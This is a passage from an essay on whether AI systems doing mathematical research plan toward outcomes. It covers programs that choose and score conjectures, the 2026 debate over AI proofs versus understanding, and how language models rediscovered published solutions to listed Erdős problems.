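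A wooden picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$. Cauchy's proof fails at the stretching step because the frame's surface can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. The count also depends on whether a ring can be a face, which the original claim didn't specify. If we erase the joint lines, the front and the back each become a single ring-shaped face, and the total is $16 - 24 + 10 = 2$ again.

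One response in the dialogue is to deny that the frame is a polyhedron. Another is to restrict the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is safe but excludes many solids for which the formula is true. A better repair is to find the step of the proof that failed and add the missing condition to the theorem. Mathematicians eventually reached the broader formula $V - E + F = 2 - 2g$, where $g$, which was not in the original claim, is the number of holes through the solid. This formula applies to solids with no cavities or ring-shaped faces, and gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame.

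Suppose a planner had the fixed goal of proving $V - E + F = 2$ for every polyhedron. The picture-frame polyhedron is a counterexample, so the planner would fail. If its goal were instead to determine whether the claim is true, the same counterexample would let it succeed. It would have no reason to look for the genus $g$ in either case.

A planner could represent the whole episode if it had a wider goal, such as finding a true and informative law about $V$, $E$ and $F$. It could then change statements and definitions, and it would score the convex version against the version with $g$. Some AI systems that generate conjectures already use scores of this sort. But if the score rewarded only truth and generality, the statement that $V - E + F$ is always a whole number would be a perfect answer. Mathematicians prefer $2 - 2g$ partly because it explains the exceptions, and partly because the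 ideas behind it proved useful throughout topology, which nobody could have scored in advance.

Someone can also always name, after the fact, a wider goal that a mathematician's moves happened to serve, much as Shah's twitching robot maximizes some utility function. The planning description explains something only if it predicts which repair mathematicians will choose. Even then, the goal would still be about polyhedra, so planning of this kind can be flexible and remain task-bounded.

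In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former research mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes work that began without even a false statement to correct. It led to Theorem 0.5, which he counts as his second-best result. Once he had the right definitions, the theorem was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and inventing concepts that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture in his field. That did far more for his reputation, although he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. A planner needs some way to recognize success. At the start, Bessis could not have written down a test for it, though he evidently had some sense of whether he was getting closer.

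### What research is for

William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. As a young man, he proved results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, so quickly that other people began leaving the subject. He did not think he had exhausted it, but his papers had proved the theorems without conveying the way of thinking behind them. He therefore put much more effort into explaining his thinking when he moved to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces.

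AI has made Thurston's point urgent. On September 11, 2026, days after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, published a joint statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of new understanding, because the solver had almost certainly found a new idea, which others would then spend years simplifying and teaching. The signatories fear that AI companies are pursuing solutions for their own sake, which in planning terms means treating a subgoal as the goal.

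Tao argued this point in a lecture at Caltech on October 9, as The Indian Express reported in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people but are not destinations, and argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution. He said that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. Gowers's afternoons with the cubes are a small example of what would have been lost if a machine had given him the proof.

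In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe a "penumbra" of motivation, analogy and experiment around the deductive core of an argument. It helps readers understand why the argument works and where else it might apply. Human authors usually include some of this without trying. A system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but from which readers learn very little. When they wrote the paper, Klowden and Tao thought that deep conjectures were still beyond a fully autonomous AI. By September Tao had signed a statement that AI could solve major problems in many fields, so proof had separated from insight sooner than they expected.

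In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding should matter even to people who only want answers, because nobody can work out what they need to know without the relevant understanding. Every model of planning needs a goal as input, and on Cohn's account people need understanding to supply a sensible one.

Not everyone accepts that understanding comes first. Gowers agreed with much of the statement but declined to sign it, because he thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum. Some want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others want understanding and use problems to get it. He made the same distinction in his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. Two such people might behave almost identically for years, so nobody could tell from a record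 of their work which goal was the final one. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too long for any one person to absorb fully.

Neither side mentions that the disagreement affects the consequentialism claim. If research aims at human understanding rather than true theorems, success requires a change in people, whereas a system can prove a theorem without any outcome outside mathematics. At a Stanford symposium, Tao proposed judging a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). A system that planned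 for that result would have to predict what its audience knows and what they will struggle to follow. This is planning over world outcomes, though of the harmless kind that every teacher does. So research as Thurston and the medallists define it fits the claim better than proving theorems does, but the medallists complain that AI companies have not been training systems to do it.

### How far to trust the accounts

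People are bad at reporting how they think. In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier set a cord swinging by brushing against it as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within a minute. Afterward, fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, and one, a psychologist, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

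Some of the mathematical accounts are even less reliable. Poincaré was describing events from nearly thirty years earlier. Papers he submitted for a prize in 1880 show that he was already using non-Euclidean geometry, but not how he came to think of it. Gowers warns that his own story is a reconstruction from a few traces of memory, and Lakatos tidied the history of Euler's formula to present it as a classroom discussion. Klowden and Tao point out that the research literature records successful proofs but little of the search that led to them, which also leaves AI developers with little data on that search. Bessis partly blames professional pride for this omission, since mathematicians earn status for hard theorems and almost none for definitions or for talking about intuition.

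A mathematician may have been planning even if their account of the work mentions no plan. Michael Atiyah, whom Gowers quotes in the 2000 essay, said that he did not choose problems but moved around in the mathematical waters and followed up whatever emerged. Some part of him still chose what to follow up, perhaps by predicting where it would lead. It is just as easy to infer a plan where there was none, because a finished paper can make a lucky find look planned.

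Recordings made while people work are better evidence. Newell and Simon developed their program partly from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they did logic exercises. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld recorded students and a mathematician working on unfamiliar geometry problems. The students tended to pick an approach quickly and stay with it until time ran out. The mathematician spent more than half his time making sense of the problem and kept asking whether his current approach was worth continuing. His method looks a good deal like planning, but Schoenfeld supplied the problems, so the recordings show nothing about how people choose them.

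The statements from 2026 are mostly about what research ought to achieve, and their authors have a stake in the answer. Lior Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that mathematicians have neglected the students and ideas that the medallists call their most precious resources, and so have not behaved as if understanding were their main goal. Nguyen works for an AI company, and Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

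Even a perfect account of how people make discoveries would describe only one way of doing research, but the stronger reading of the consequentialism claim requires that no other way exist. Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, and he says one of the main reasons for the work has disappeared.

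## Choosing questions, making conjectures and building theory

A mathematical question can be worth asking even when nobody needs the answer. Hardly anything follows from Fermat's Last Theorem, yet *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) credits the problem with starting algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers. If a question gets its value from later results, choosing one well looks like consequentialist planning. The value of working on a question $q$ would be something like

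$$V(q) = \sum_r \big[P(r \mid q) - P(r \mid \text{not } q)\big]\, w(r),$$

where $r$ runs over possible later results, $w(r)$ is the worth of each, and the bracket measures how much likelier $r$ becomes if someone works on $q$. Much of this depends on what other mathematicians do with the answer, so a system that estimated it would be planning partly over world outcomes. The number theorist Bryan Birch has proposed a test for machine discoveries that also depends on their effects. According to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), one of its conditions is that a discovery be important enough to lead to new research.

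But nobody could have calculated $V$ for Fermat's problem in the 1630s, because the relevant number systems did not exist yet. On the rival account, mathematicians choose by taste. They have learned from experience what good questions look like, and they give a new one a score $I(q, S)$ that depends only on the question and on $S$, the present state of mathematics. A chess program's value function rates positions in much the same way. Taste may have formed because certain kinds of question proved fruitful in the past, but mathematicians who have it can use it without looking ahead. If taste is enough, then choosing questions does not require planning, even though it seemed to be the part of research that needed planning most.

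### Measures that programmers wrote by hand

Programs have chosen questions by taste since the 1970s, with programmers supplying the taste. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, began with simple concepts about sets and used 243 rules of thumb to create new ones, as Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, recount. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task came with reasons for doing it, which had ratings $r_1, r_2, \dots$, and its priority was roughly

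$$\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \cdots} \times W,$$

where $W$ was a weighted average of the worth of the concept and the operation involved. AM did the top task and then looked at the list again. It arrived at prime numbers and at the conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way, but it did not try to prove anything. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM had worked partly because short programs in its language, Lisp, often happen to express interesting mathematics.

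Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, looked for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In its later versions, it kept a formula $f$ as a conjectured upper limit on a property $\alpha$ if

$$f(G) \ge \alpha(G) \text{ for every stored graph } G, \quad \text{and} \quad f(G) < \min_i f_i(G) \text{ for at least one,}$$

where the $f_i$ were the limits it already had. A conjecture had to fit every known example and improve on earlier conjectures somewhere. Graffiti conjectured, for instance, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. In a ring of five points, these numbers are 1.5 and 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

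The Ramanujan Machine, which a group in Israel published in 2021, searches for formulas involving constants such as $\pi$ and $e$. It calculates both sides of a possible equation and keeps it if $|L - R| < 10^{-k}$ for some large $k$. One of its finds was

$$\frac{e}{e-2} = 4 - \cfrac{1}{5 - \cfrac{2}{6 - \cfrac{3}{7 - \cfrac{4}{8 - \cdots}}}}$$

Stopping at the 8 gives 3.78443, and the left side is 3.78442. Agreement to many digits is good evidence that an equation is true, but it doesn't show whether the equation is worth proving.

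HR, a program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, built new concepts out of old ones. A program like this that knows divisibility can reach "even" in one step, by fixing the divisor at 2, and "prime" in two, by counting a number's divisors and then requiring exactly two. HR also scored its concepts in several ways, and Tsoukalas and colleagues reimplemented five of those measures.

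| Measure | Formula | Even | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ number of inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Applicability | examples ÷ (examples + non-examples) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ number of construction steps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Novelty (lower means more novel) | share of known concepts with the same examples | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Productivity | share of known concepts built from this one | 0 | 0 |

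With equal weights, even numbers score 2.55 and primes 1.95, so the program would develop even numbers first, although primes lead to far more mathematics. Productivity is the only measure based on how a concept is later used, and it is zero for every new concept, so it can't help the program choose among them, though it can later confirm that a choice was good.

### Programs that learn what to pursue

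In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) used difficulty instead of such measures. Their system, Minimo, starts with an untrained language model and the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory. Separate software restricts the model to well-formed statements. In each of five rounds, the model writes 200 conjectures, and a look-ahead search guided by the same model tries to prove them. The results then become training data for both conjecturing and proving.

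Suppose a proof consists of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and the model had given each action $a_t$ the probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ in the state $s_t$ where the search took it. The difficulty of the conjecture is then

$$D = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Minimo measures a conjecture's difficulty as the negative natural log of the probability its model gave the proof. A three-step proof scores about 2.1 if the model gave every step a probability of one half, and about 6.9 if it gave every step one tenth. Minimo labels the hardest 10 percent of conjectures in the latest batch "hard", the easiest 50 percent "trivial" and the rest "easy", and the model learns to write conjectures with a given label.

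At first Minimo proved only 10 to 20 percent of its conjectures. But a failed search often proves something else, so an attempt to prove $2 + 1 = 0$ might produce a proof of $2 + 1 = 3$. Minimo adds these accidental theorems to its training data as if they had been the goal. With this step, the average proof of its group theory conjectures grew from 2.67 steps to 5, whereas without it the conjectures became easy and stayed easy. Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a beginners' Lean game, although it had trained on neither.

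Minimo's conjectures were dull. By the last round, the group theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$ then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, where $e$ is the element that leaves everything unchanged. Minimo cannot save lemmas or define new concepts, so it usually makes a statement harder by making it longer. It plans its proofs but not its choice of conjectures, and the results suggest that choosing conjectures for their difficulty is a poor substitute for judging which ones are interesting.

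Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn the measure of interest itself. Their environment, FERMAT, lets a program define concepts, state conjectures and send them to an automatic prover. A scoring program $I(m, S)$ rates each new item $m$ in the context of the current theory $S$, and the best one is

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big].$$

$R_t$ is 1 if step $t$ produces something on a list of known mathematics and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later discoveries. The list for number theory had 180 items from an introductory textbook. To find good scoring programs, the researchers used *evolutionary program search*, a loop in which a language model rewrites programs, another program ranks the results, and the model rewrites the best ones again.

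Starting from basic arithmetic, a program that acted at random found an average of 4.4 listed items per one-minute run, and the best of HR's measures found 8.6. Scoring programs that the language model GPT-4o wrote without any evolution averaged 6.5, while evolved scoring programs averaged 22.4 and found powers and prime numbers. A version that also saved useful subroutines averaged 24.0, but its results varied so much that the difference means little. Even the good runs tended to stall after finding primes, because the theory was by then too cluttered for the program to do much with them.

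Both accounts of choice describe part of this system. The search for $I$ is outcome-directed, since it keeps a scoring program only if the program leads to items on the list. After the search, the selected program rates what it is given without predicting where it will lead, so outcomes are considered only during training. People also wrote the list that defined success, and it contained only known mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn to judge known mathematics, but this ability may not extend to new mathematics.

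### Predicting what mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared such scores with mathematicians' own choices. Contributors to Mathlib mark the main results of each file, give some theorems names, and maintain lists of important ones. For each of these three kinds of selection, Gangloff fitted a score

$$I_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, \varphi_k(x),$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is a feature of theorem $x$, such as the length of its statement or the depth of the chain of results beneath its proof, and $w_{c,k}$ is how much that feature counts in selection $c$. Success is the chance that the score ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield, so guessing gets 50 percent.

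The scores reached 78 percent for main results and 83 percent for both listed and named theorems, using only information available when each theorem was proved. Adding data on how often later proofs used the theorem raised these scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. A single set of weights for all three kinds of selection kept 91 to 99 percent of the predictive power, which suggests that much of this taste is shared. I know of no better evidence for the rival account.

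But many of Gangloff's best features describe the proof, which a person choosing a question does not have yet. In 20,144 research papers, features of the statement alone scored only 53 percent at picking out the results that authors had put in their introductions. A language model given only the statements in Mathlib did much better, at 76 to 81 percent, but Gangloff attributes some of its skill to what it had learned about which theorems mathematicians teach and celebrate.

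Mathematicians may also highlight results that turn out not to matter. Gangloff compared results within the same paper to see which ones later papers cited by number. A result's placement in the introduction and its label, as a theorem or something lesser, together predicted citation 62.5 percent of the time. Either authors are not very good at judging which of their results others will use, or they do not choose which to highlight on that basis.

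Taste seems to work reasonably well for theorems but poorly for the concepts from which mathematicians build theories. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 handwritten definitions as main ones. Features of the definition predicted these choices 61 percent of the time, a language model 55 percent, and later use 68 percent. In Mathlib's history, mathematicians could not tell in advance from a definition's form how useful it would be.

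An AI agent that relied on the scores could also misjudge theorems. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of important theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. After Gangloff removed features that gave away the answer, the score ranked the real theorem first in 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for guessing. This small advantage did not carry over to new types of variant. An agent would need to tell important theorems from dull variants to revise a statement until it is worth proving, as Lakatos's students did with Euler's formula.

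### Questions that language models wrote

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, had one language model write research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, while another criticized them until it accepted them. Chen and Jiang supplied 200 research directions and a description of a good problem, which should be deep, simple to state and able to connect different fields. The system produced 665 problems. Chen and Jiang report that many were new to experts and worth studying, but they don't say how many problems received each rating, and they call the problems "not so exciting".

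One of Chen and Jiang's two examples is the question of whether an exotic sphere, which is continuously but not smoothly equivalent to an ordinary sphere, can be the "soul", or compact core, of an infinite space without negative curvature. The system's first version of the question, which concerns twisted spaces, may be hard. The system then offered a restatement that it presented as equivalent, but the restated question has a known answer. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer described a seven-dimensional exotic sphere without negative curvature, and combining that sphere with a straight line gives a space whose soul is the sphere. Neither the critic model nor Chen and Jiang's own check caught the mistake.

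*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) reports a more careful experiment, which compared two ways of generating conjectures. In each run, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 was given one of 30 published papers and asked for one new conjecture, with a budget of 7 dollars, 150 steps and an hour. One agent had no prescribed method. The other built a graph of theorems from related papers, recording how each theorem's setting, assumptions and conclusion differed from those of the theorem it built on.

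One of the papers proves a result about relabeling finitely many positions in Wythoff Nim, a game in which players remove counters from two piles. The unconstrained agent made a conjecture about relabeling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent with the graph found an older theorem about a family of related games and conjectured that a similar result holds for every finite relabeling of every game in the family.

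Three language models judged each pair of conjectures. They preferred the graph method in 50 of 90 judgments and the other method in 29, with 11 ties. They found the graph method's conjectures more significant but less plausible. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which method produced them, and preferred the graph method 8 times to 4. With so few comparisons, that result is consistent with no real preference. The models' preference was not statistically significant either when Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each of the 30 papers once. The experiment also didn't include conjectures by people, so it cannot show whether either agent chose well by human standards.

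Both agents could search the literature, and each had to settle on one conjecture. The graph recorded how earlier theorems had developed from one another, which suggested a next step by analogy. Neither agent had to predict where the next step would lead.

Other systems leave more of the judging to software. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026), each candidate is scored out of ten for how fundamental, novel and potentially significant it is, then checked in Lean. *MECA* (2026) describes agents that work within a research direction fixed beforehand and refine a conjecture alongside partial progress toward proving it. These agents produced 100 open problems for automatic provers.

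There is some reason to distrust language models' judgments of how interesting a problem is. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) had 63 people with college mathematics experience and 12 models rate contest problems. The average ratings of people and models agreed fairly well, with squared correlations of 0.48 to 0.78. But the squared correlation between a person's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47, while for models trained to reason at length it was 0.9 or higher. Those models seem to treat hard problems as interesting, much as Minimo does by design. On problems written by language models, even the best judge's ratings correlated only weakly with people's. But the people in the study were not research mathematicians, and contest problems are only a small part of mathematics.

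### Who chose the questions behind the major results

*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a "checklist model" in which mathematics advances mainly by solving problems that people have designated as major. AI companies have mostly followed this model, and many lists of problems are available to them. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gathers 12,151 records of open problems from 62 collections, and *OEIS Open* (2026) takes conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

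Smaller projects also began with questions people had already posed. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes three results researchers obtained with language models in late 2025, including one about whether a standard optimization method converges to a single point. Erdős problems became a popular test around the same time, according to *Bolzano* (2026). *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) explains that experts supplied the First Proof project with questions they had answered but not yet published. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*.

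| Result | Who posed the question | Did the AI system choose it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal scores on the 2025 Olympiad problems | The contest's organizers | No | Mishra and colleagues |
| Convergence of Nesterov's optimization method, late 2025 | Researchers in optimization | No | *Judging What We Cannot Solve* |
| Erdős problems, from late 2025 | Erdős | No | *Bolzano* |
| First Proof, February and June 2026 | Experts with unpublished solutions | No | Boldt |
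| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Erdős | No | Gangloff |
| Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, July 2026 | Graph theorists in the 1970s | No | Boldt |
| Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Ott-Heinrich Keller, in 1939 | No | *OEIS Open* |
| Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | Fermat | No | Gangloff |
| Claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | Mathematicians; on the Clay Institute's prize list | No | Kasirzadeh |
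| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Various people | Unclear | CNA |
| Claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Nineteenth-century mathematicians | No | CNA |
| 665 problems in differential geometry, March 2026 | The system, within 200 directions that people supplied | **Partly** | Chen and Jiang |
| Conjectures from 30 papers, November 2026 | The agents, starting from a paper that people supplied | **Partly** | Kambhamettu and colleagues |
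| Neural Jacobian Conjecture, 2026 | The Moonshine system | **Yes**, on its developers' account | *Moonshine* |

*Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the clearest case of a system choosing its own question. Its agent, built around making conjectures, looked at the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map can be reversed. The agent then formulated and explored a related conjecture about a class of neural networks instead of trying to settle the original. The new conjecture is still close to a famous old one, and mathematicians have not yet shown that the new one matters.

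The table is probably biased against systems that choose their own questions. A solution to a famous problem gets attention immediately because everyone already agrees that the problem is important, while a good new question might go unnoticed until other people have used it. Still, the major successes offer almost no evidence about whether AI systems can choose research questions well, with or without planning.

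### Building theory

People can develop new theory while answering someone else's question, as Grothendieck did in his work on Weil's conjectures. An AI system might do the same, so evaluating it involves examining the content of its proofs as well as the origin of the question. Chen and Jiang distinguish three kinds of creativity: constructing a new object, such as a counterexample; inventing a method; and introducing a concept, which they rank highest. Their example of a concept is the Riemannian metric, which made modern differential geometry possible.

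So far, experts have found new objects and methods in AI proofs more often than new concepts. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture produced a counterexample. The cycle double cover conjecture says that in any graph where removing a single line never disconnects anything, some collection of loops uses every line exactly twice. Boldt says that the AI proof of this conjecture was short and relied on earlier work plus one essential new trick. According to *Bolzano*, the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved by early 2026 could generally be solved with straightforward techniques. Gangloff thinks that up to late 2026, AI systems worked toward fixed objectives within a more or less fixed set of concepts, and that models do not yet reshape those concepts as mathematicians do.

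FERMAT created definitions without a person asking for each one. It started with only zero, the operation of adding one, and equality, and reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and a function that counts divisors. But mathematicians had long known all of these, and the scoring programs had evolved to find them.

Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. A system could try thousands of definitions, prove what it can with each, and discard those that don't shorten proofs or connect results. It would need a great deal of computing power and a way to measure usefulness, but it would not have to rely on taste or predict which definitions would succeed. The work could also remain task-bounded. Nobody has yet shown that this approach produces a theory that mathematicians want.

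Litt assumes that AI systems "robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics" will arrive soon. Even if a machine could identify what people find interesting and generate more fundamental questions than they do, he still sees a need for mathematicians, because the machine's answers alone would not give anyone understanding. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect people to keep formulating and prioritizing questions but concede that AI may eventually do this better too.

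David Manderscheid, a mathematician writing for CNA, is more skeptical about current systems. He uses the example of compressed sensing, a method from the mid-2000s that lets a medical scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. He believes that today's AI could have sped up the work but would not have known the right questions to ask. He gives no test of this, and the example is from applied mathematics. The question was worth asking partly because patients had to lie still in a scanner for half an hour, so a system would need to know about patients and scanners as well as mathematics to come up with it on its own.

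Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist, argues in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that human judgment about which questions matter will become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. He also notes that an idea's importance may become clear only decades later. Developers can't wait that long to find out whether a system chose good questions.

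## Finding results that were already in the literature

Mathematicians with a question need to find out whether somebody has already answered it. AI systems became good at this before they could do much other research, and twice in late 2025 people mistook it for something more impressive. Both were cases of *rediscovery*, which means finding a published solution that is unknown to the people who list the problem as open.

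### The October 2025 dispute

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website and thought problem 339 looked too approachable to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* This time he gave a screenshot of the page to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI language model, and it found a published solution on the first try. People on the site's forum had discussed the problem without finding a solution.

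On October 12 the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that the model had "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sawhney had meanwhile begun working with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to look for more. Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

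Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he had not seen a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the researchers had removed most of the original posts and admitted their mistake.

The mistake was in the announcement, since GPT-5's reply to Sawhney had mentioned a reference. Olson (2025) nevertheless accused the model of taking answers from the internet and presenting them as its own, in a newspaper column titled *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. It was not unusual for a problem listed as open to have an old solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of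 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

### From a question to an old theorem

A question and its answer may share hardly any words, so a search engine often fails to connect them. Problem 515, for example, concerns functions of a complex number that are smooth everywhere, such as $e^z$. The question is whether every such function $f$ that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of $|f|^{-\lambda}$ is finite for every $\lambda > 0$.

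The first step is to translate the question into terms that another author might have used. If $F = \log|f|$, then

$$|f(z)|^{-\lambda} = e^{-\lambda F(z)},$$

and $F$ is *subharmonic*, which means that its value at the center of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The second step is to retrieve work on such functions. The relevant paper, from 1984, studies integrals of $e^{-F}$ and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The third step is to match the two, which here means noticing that the paper's theorem covers many functions besides $\log|f|$.

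The last step is to check that the old theorem implies the new statement. Wherever $f$ is zero, $\log|f|$ falls to minus infinity, so the theorem applies only if the older paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows this. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe reading the older paper closely to confirm that it does, with GPT-5 pointing them to the relevant passages. Their summary of the definition reverses the inequality, so mistakes are easy to make at this step. Nobody knows whether GPT-5 goes through these steps in this order, but it has to accomplish all of them to answer correctly.

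Sometimes the old theorem answers a slightly different question. Part of problem 750 concerns graphs whose points can't be colored with finitely many colors unless two joined points share a color. For a fixed small $\varepsilon$, is there such a graph in which every set of $m$ points includes at least $(\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon)m$ with no lines between them? A 1982 paper coauthored by Erdős shows that there is such a graph in which every set of $m$ points includes $(1-\varepsilon)m$ that split into two sides, with no lines inside either side. The larger side has at least $(1-\varepsilon)m/2$ points, which is enough. GPT-5 found the paper and added this easy argument without prompting.

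Retrieval also helps in the middle of a project, as Gowers describes in the same collection. He was trying to show that a process converged and had already worked out that it would help if a certain set of functions was compact, so he asked GPT-5 whether it was. In 22 seconds it gave him a proof that relied on a lemma he had never heard of, and he estimates that this saved him between one and three hours.

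Finding these results does not require a long chain of intermediate goals. Deciding which vocabulary to try next is a small example of the directed exploration that Byrnes describes, and looking outside the proof for a missing fact is the habit that Gillen expects to generalize. But the searches were short, and all that mattered was finding a theorem that fit the question. Retrieval is useful research work that needs little planning, and that planning can be limited to the task.

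### The Christmas claim about problem 333

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro. He believed it was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that people had not. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and, as Quanta Magazine reports, admitted that he had now "fallen for this twice". (Nobody could find earlier work that proved his and Price's next result, on problem 728.)

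Problem 333 starts with a set $A$ of whole numbers that become vanishingly rare. Is there always a set $B$ such that every member of $A$ is a sum of two members of $B$, while $B$ has far fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ members up to $N$? In 1977 Erdős and Donald Newman proved that for almost every set of $n$ numbers up to $N$, any such $B$ must have at least

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{\log N}, \; \frac{\sqrt{N}}{2}\right)$$

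members. Suppose $n$ is about $N^{0.6}$. The set is then a vanishing share of the numbers up to $N$, but for large $N$ the first quantity is bigger than the second, so $B$ needs at least $\sqrt{N}/2$ members. Joining up sets like this at larger and larger values of $N$ gives an infinite $A$ for which no $B$ works. Erdős and Newman mentioned this last move only as a familiar process. Erdős and Ronald Graham still printed the question in a 1980 book, so even the man who had proved the theorem seems not to have noticed what it implied.

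### Seven hundred listed problems

The correction on problem 333 came from a team at Google DeepMind that was already checking Bloom's list systematically. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of December 2025 the team ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia, which includes a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language, narrowed the answers to 212 that might be right.

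Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, because terms were ambiguous or, in a few cases, because the website or Erdős himself had written the problem down wrongly. In five of the other 13, Aletheia had identified a published solution. In another four, it had produced its own argument before people found a solution in print. The last four seemed to be new, although two of them settled only part of a problem.

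*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 successes include solutions Aletheia merely retrieved, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The result therefore shouldn't be read as 13 successes in 700 attempts at proof.

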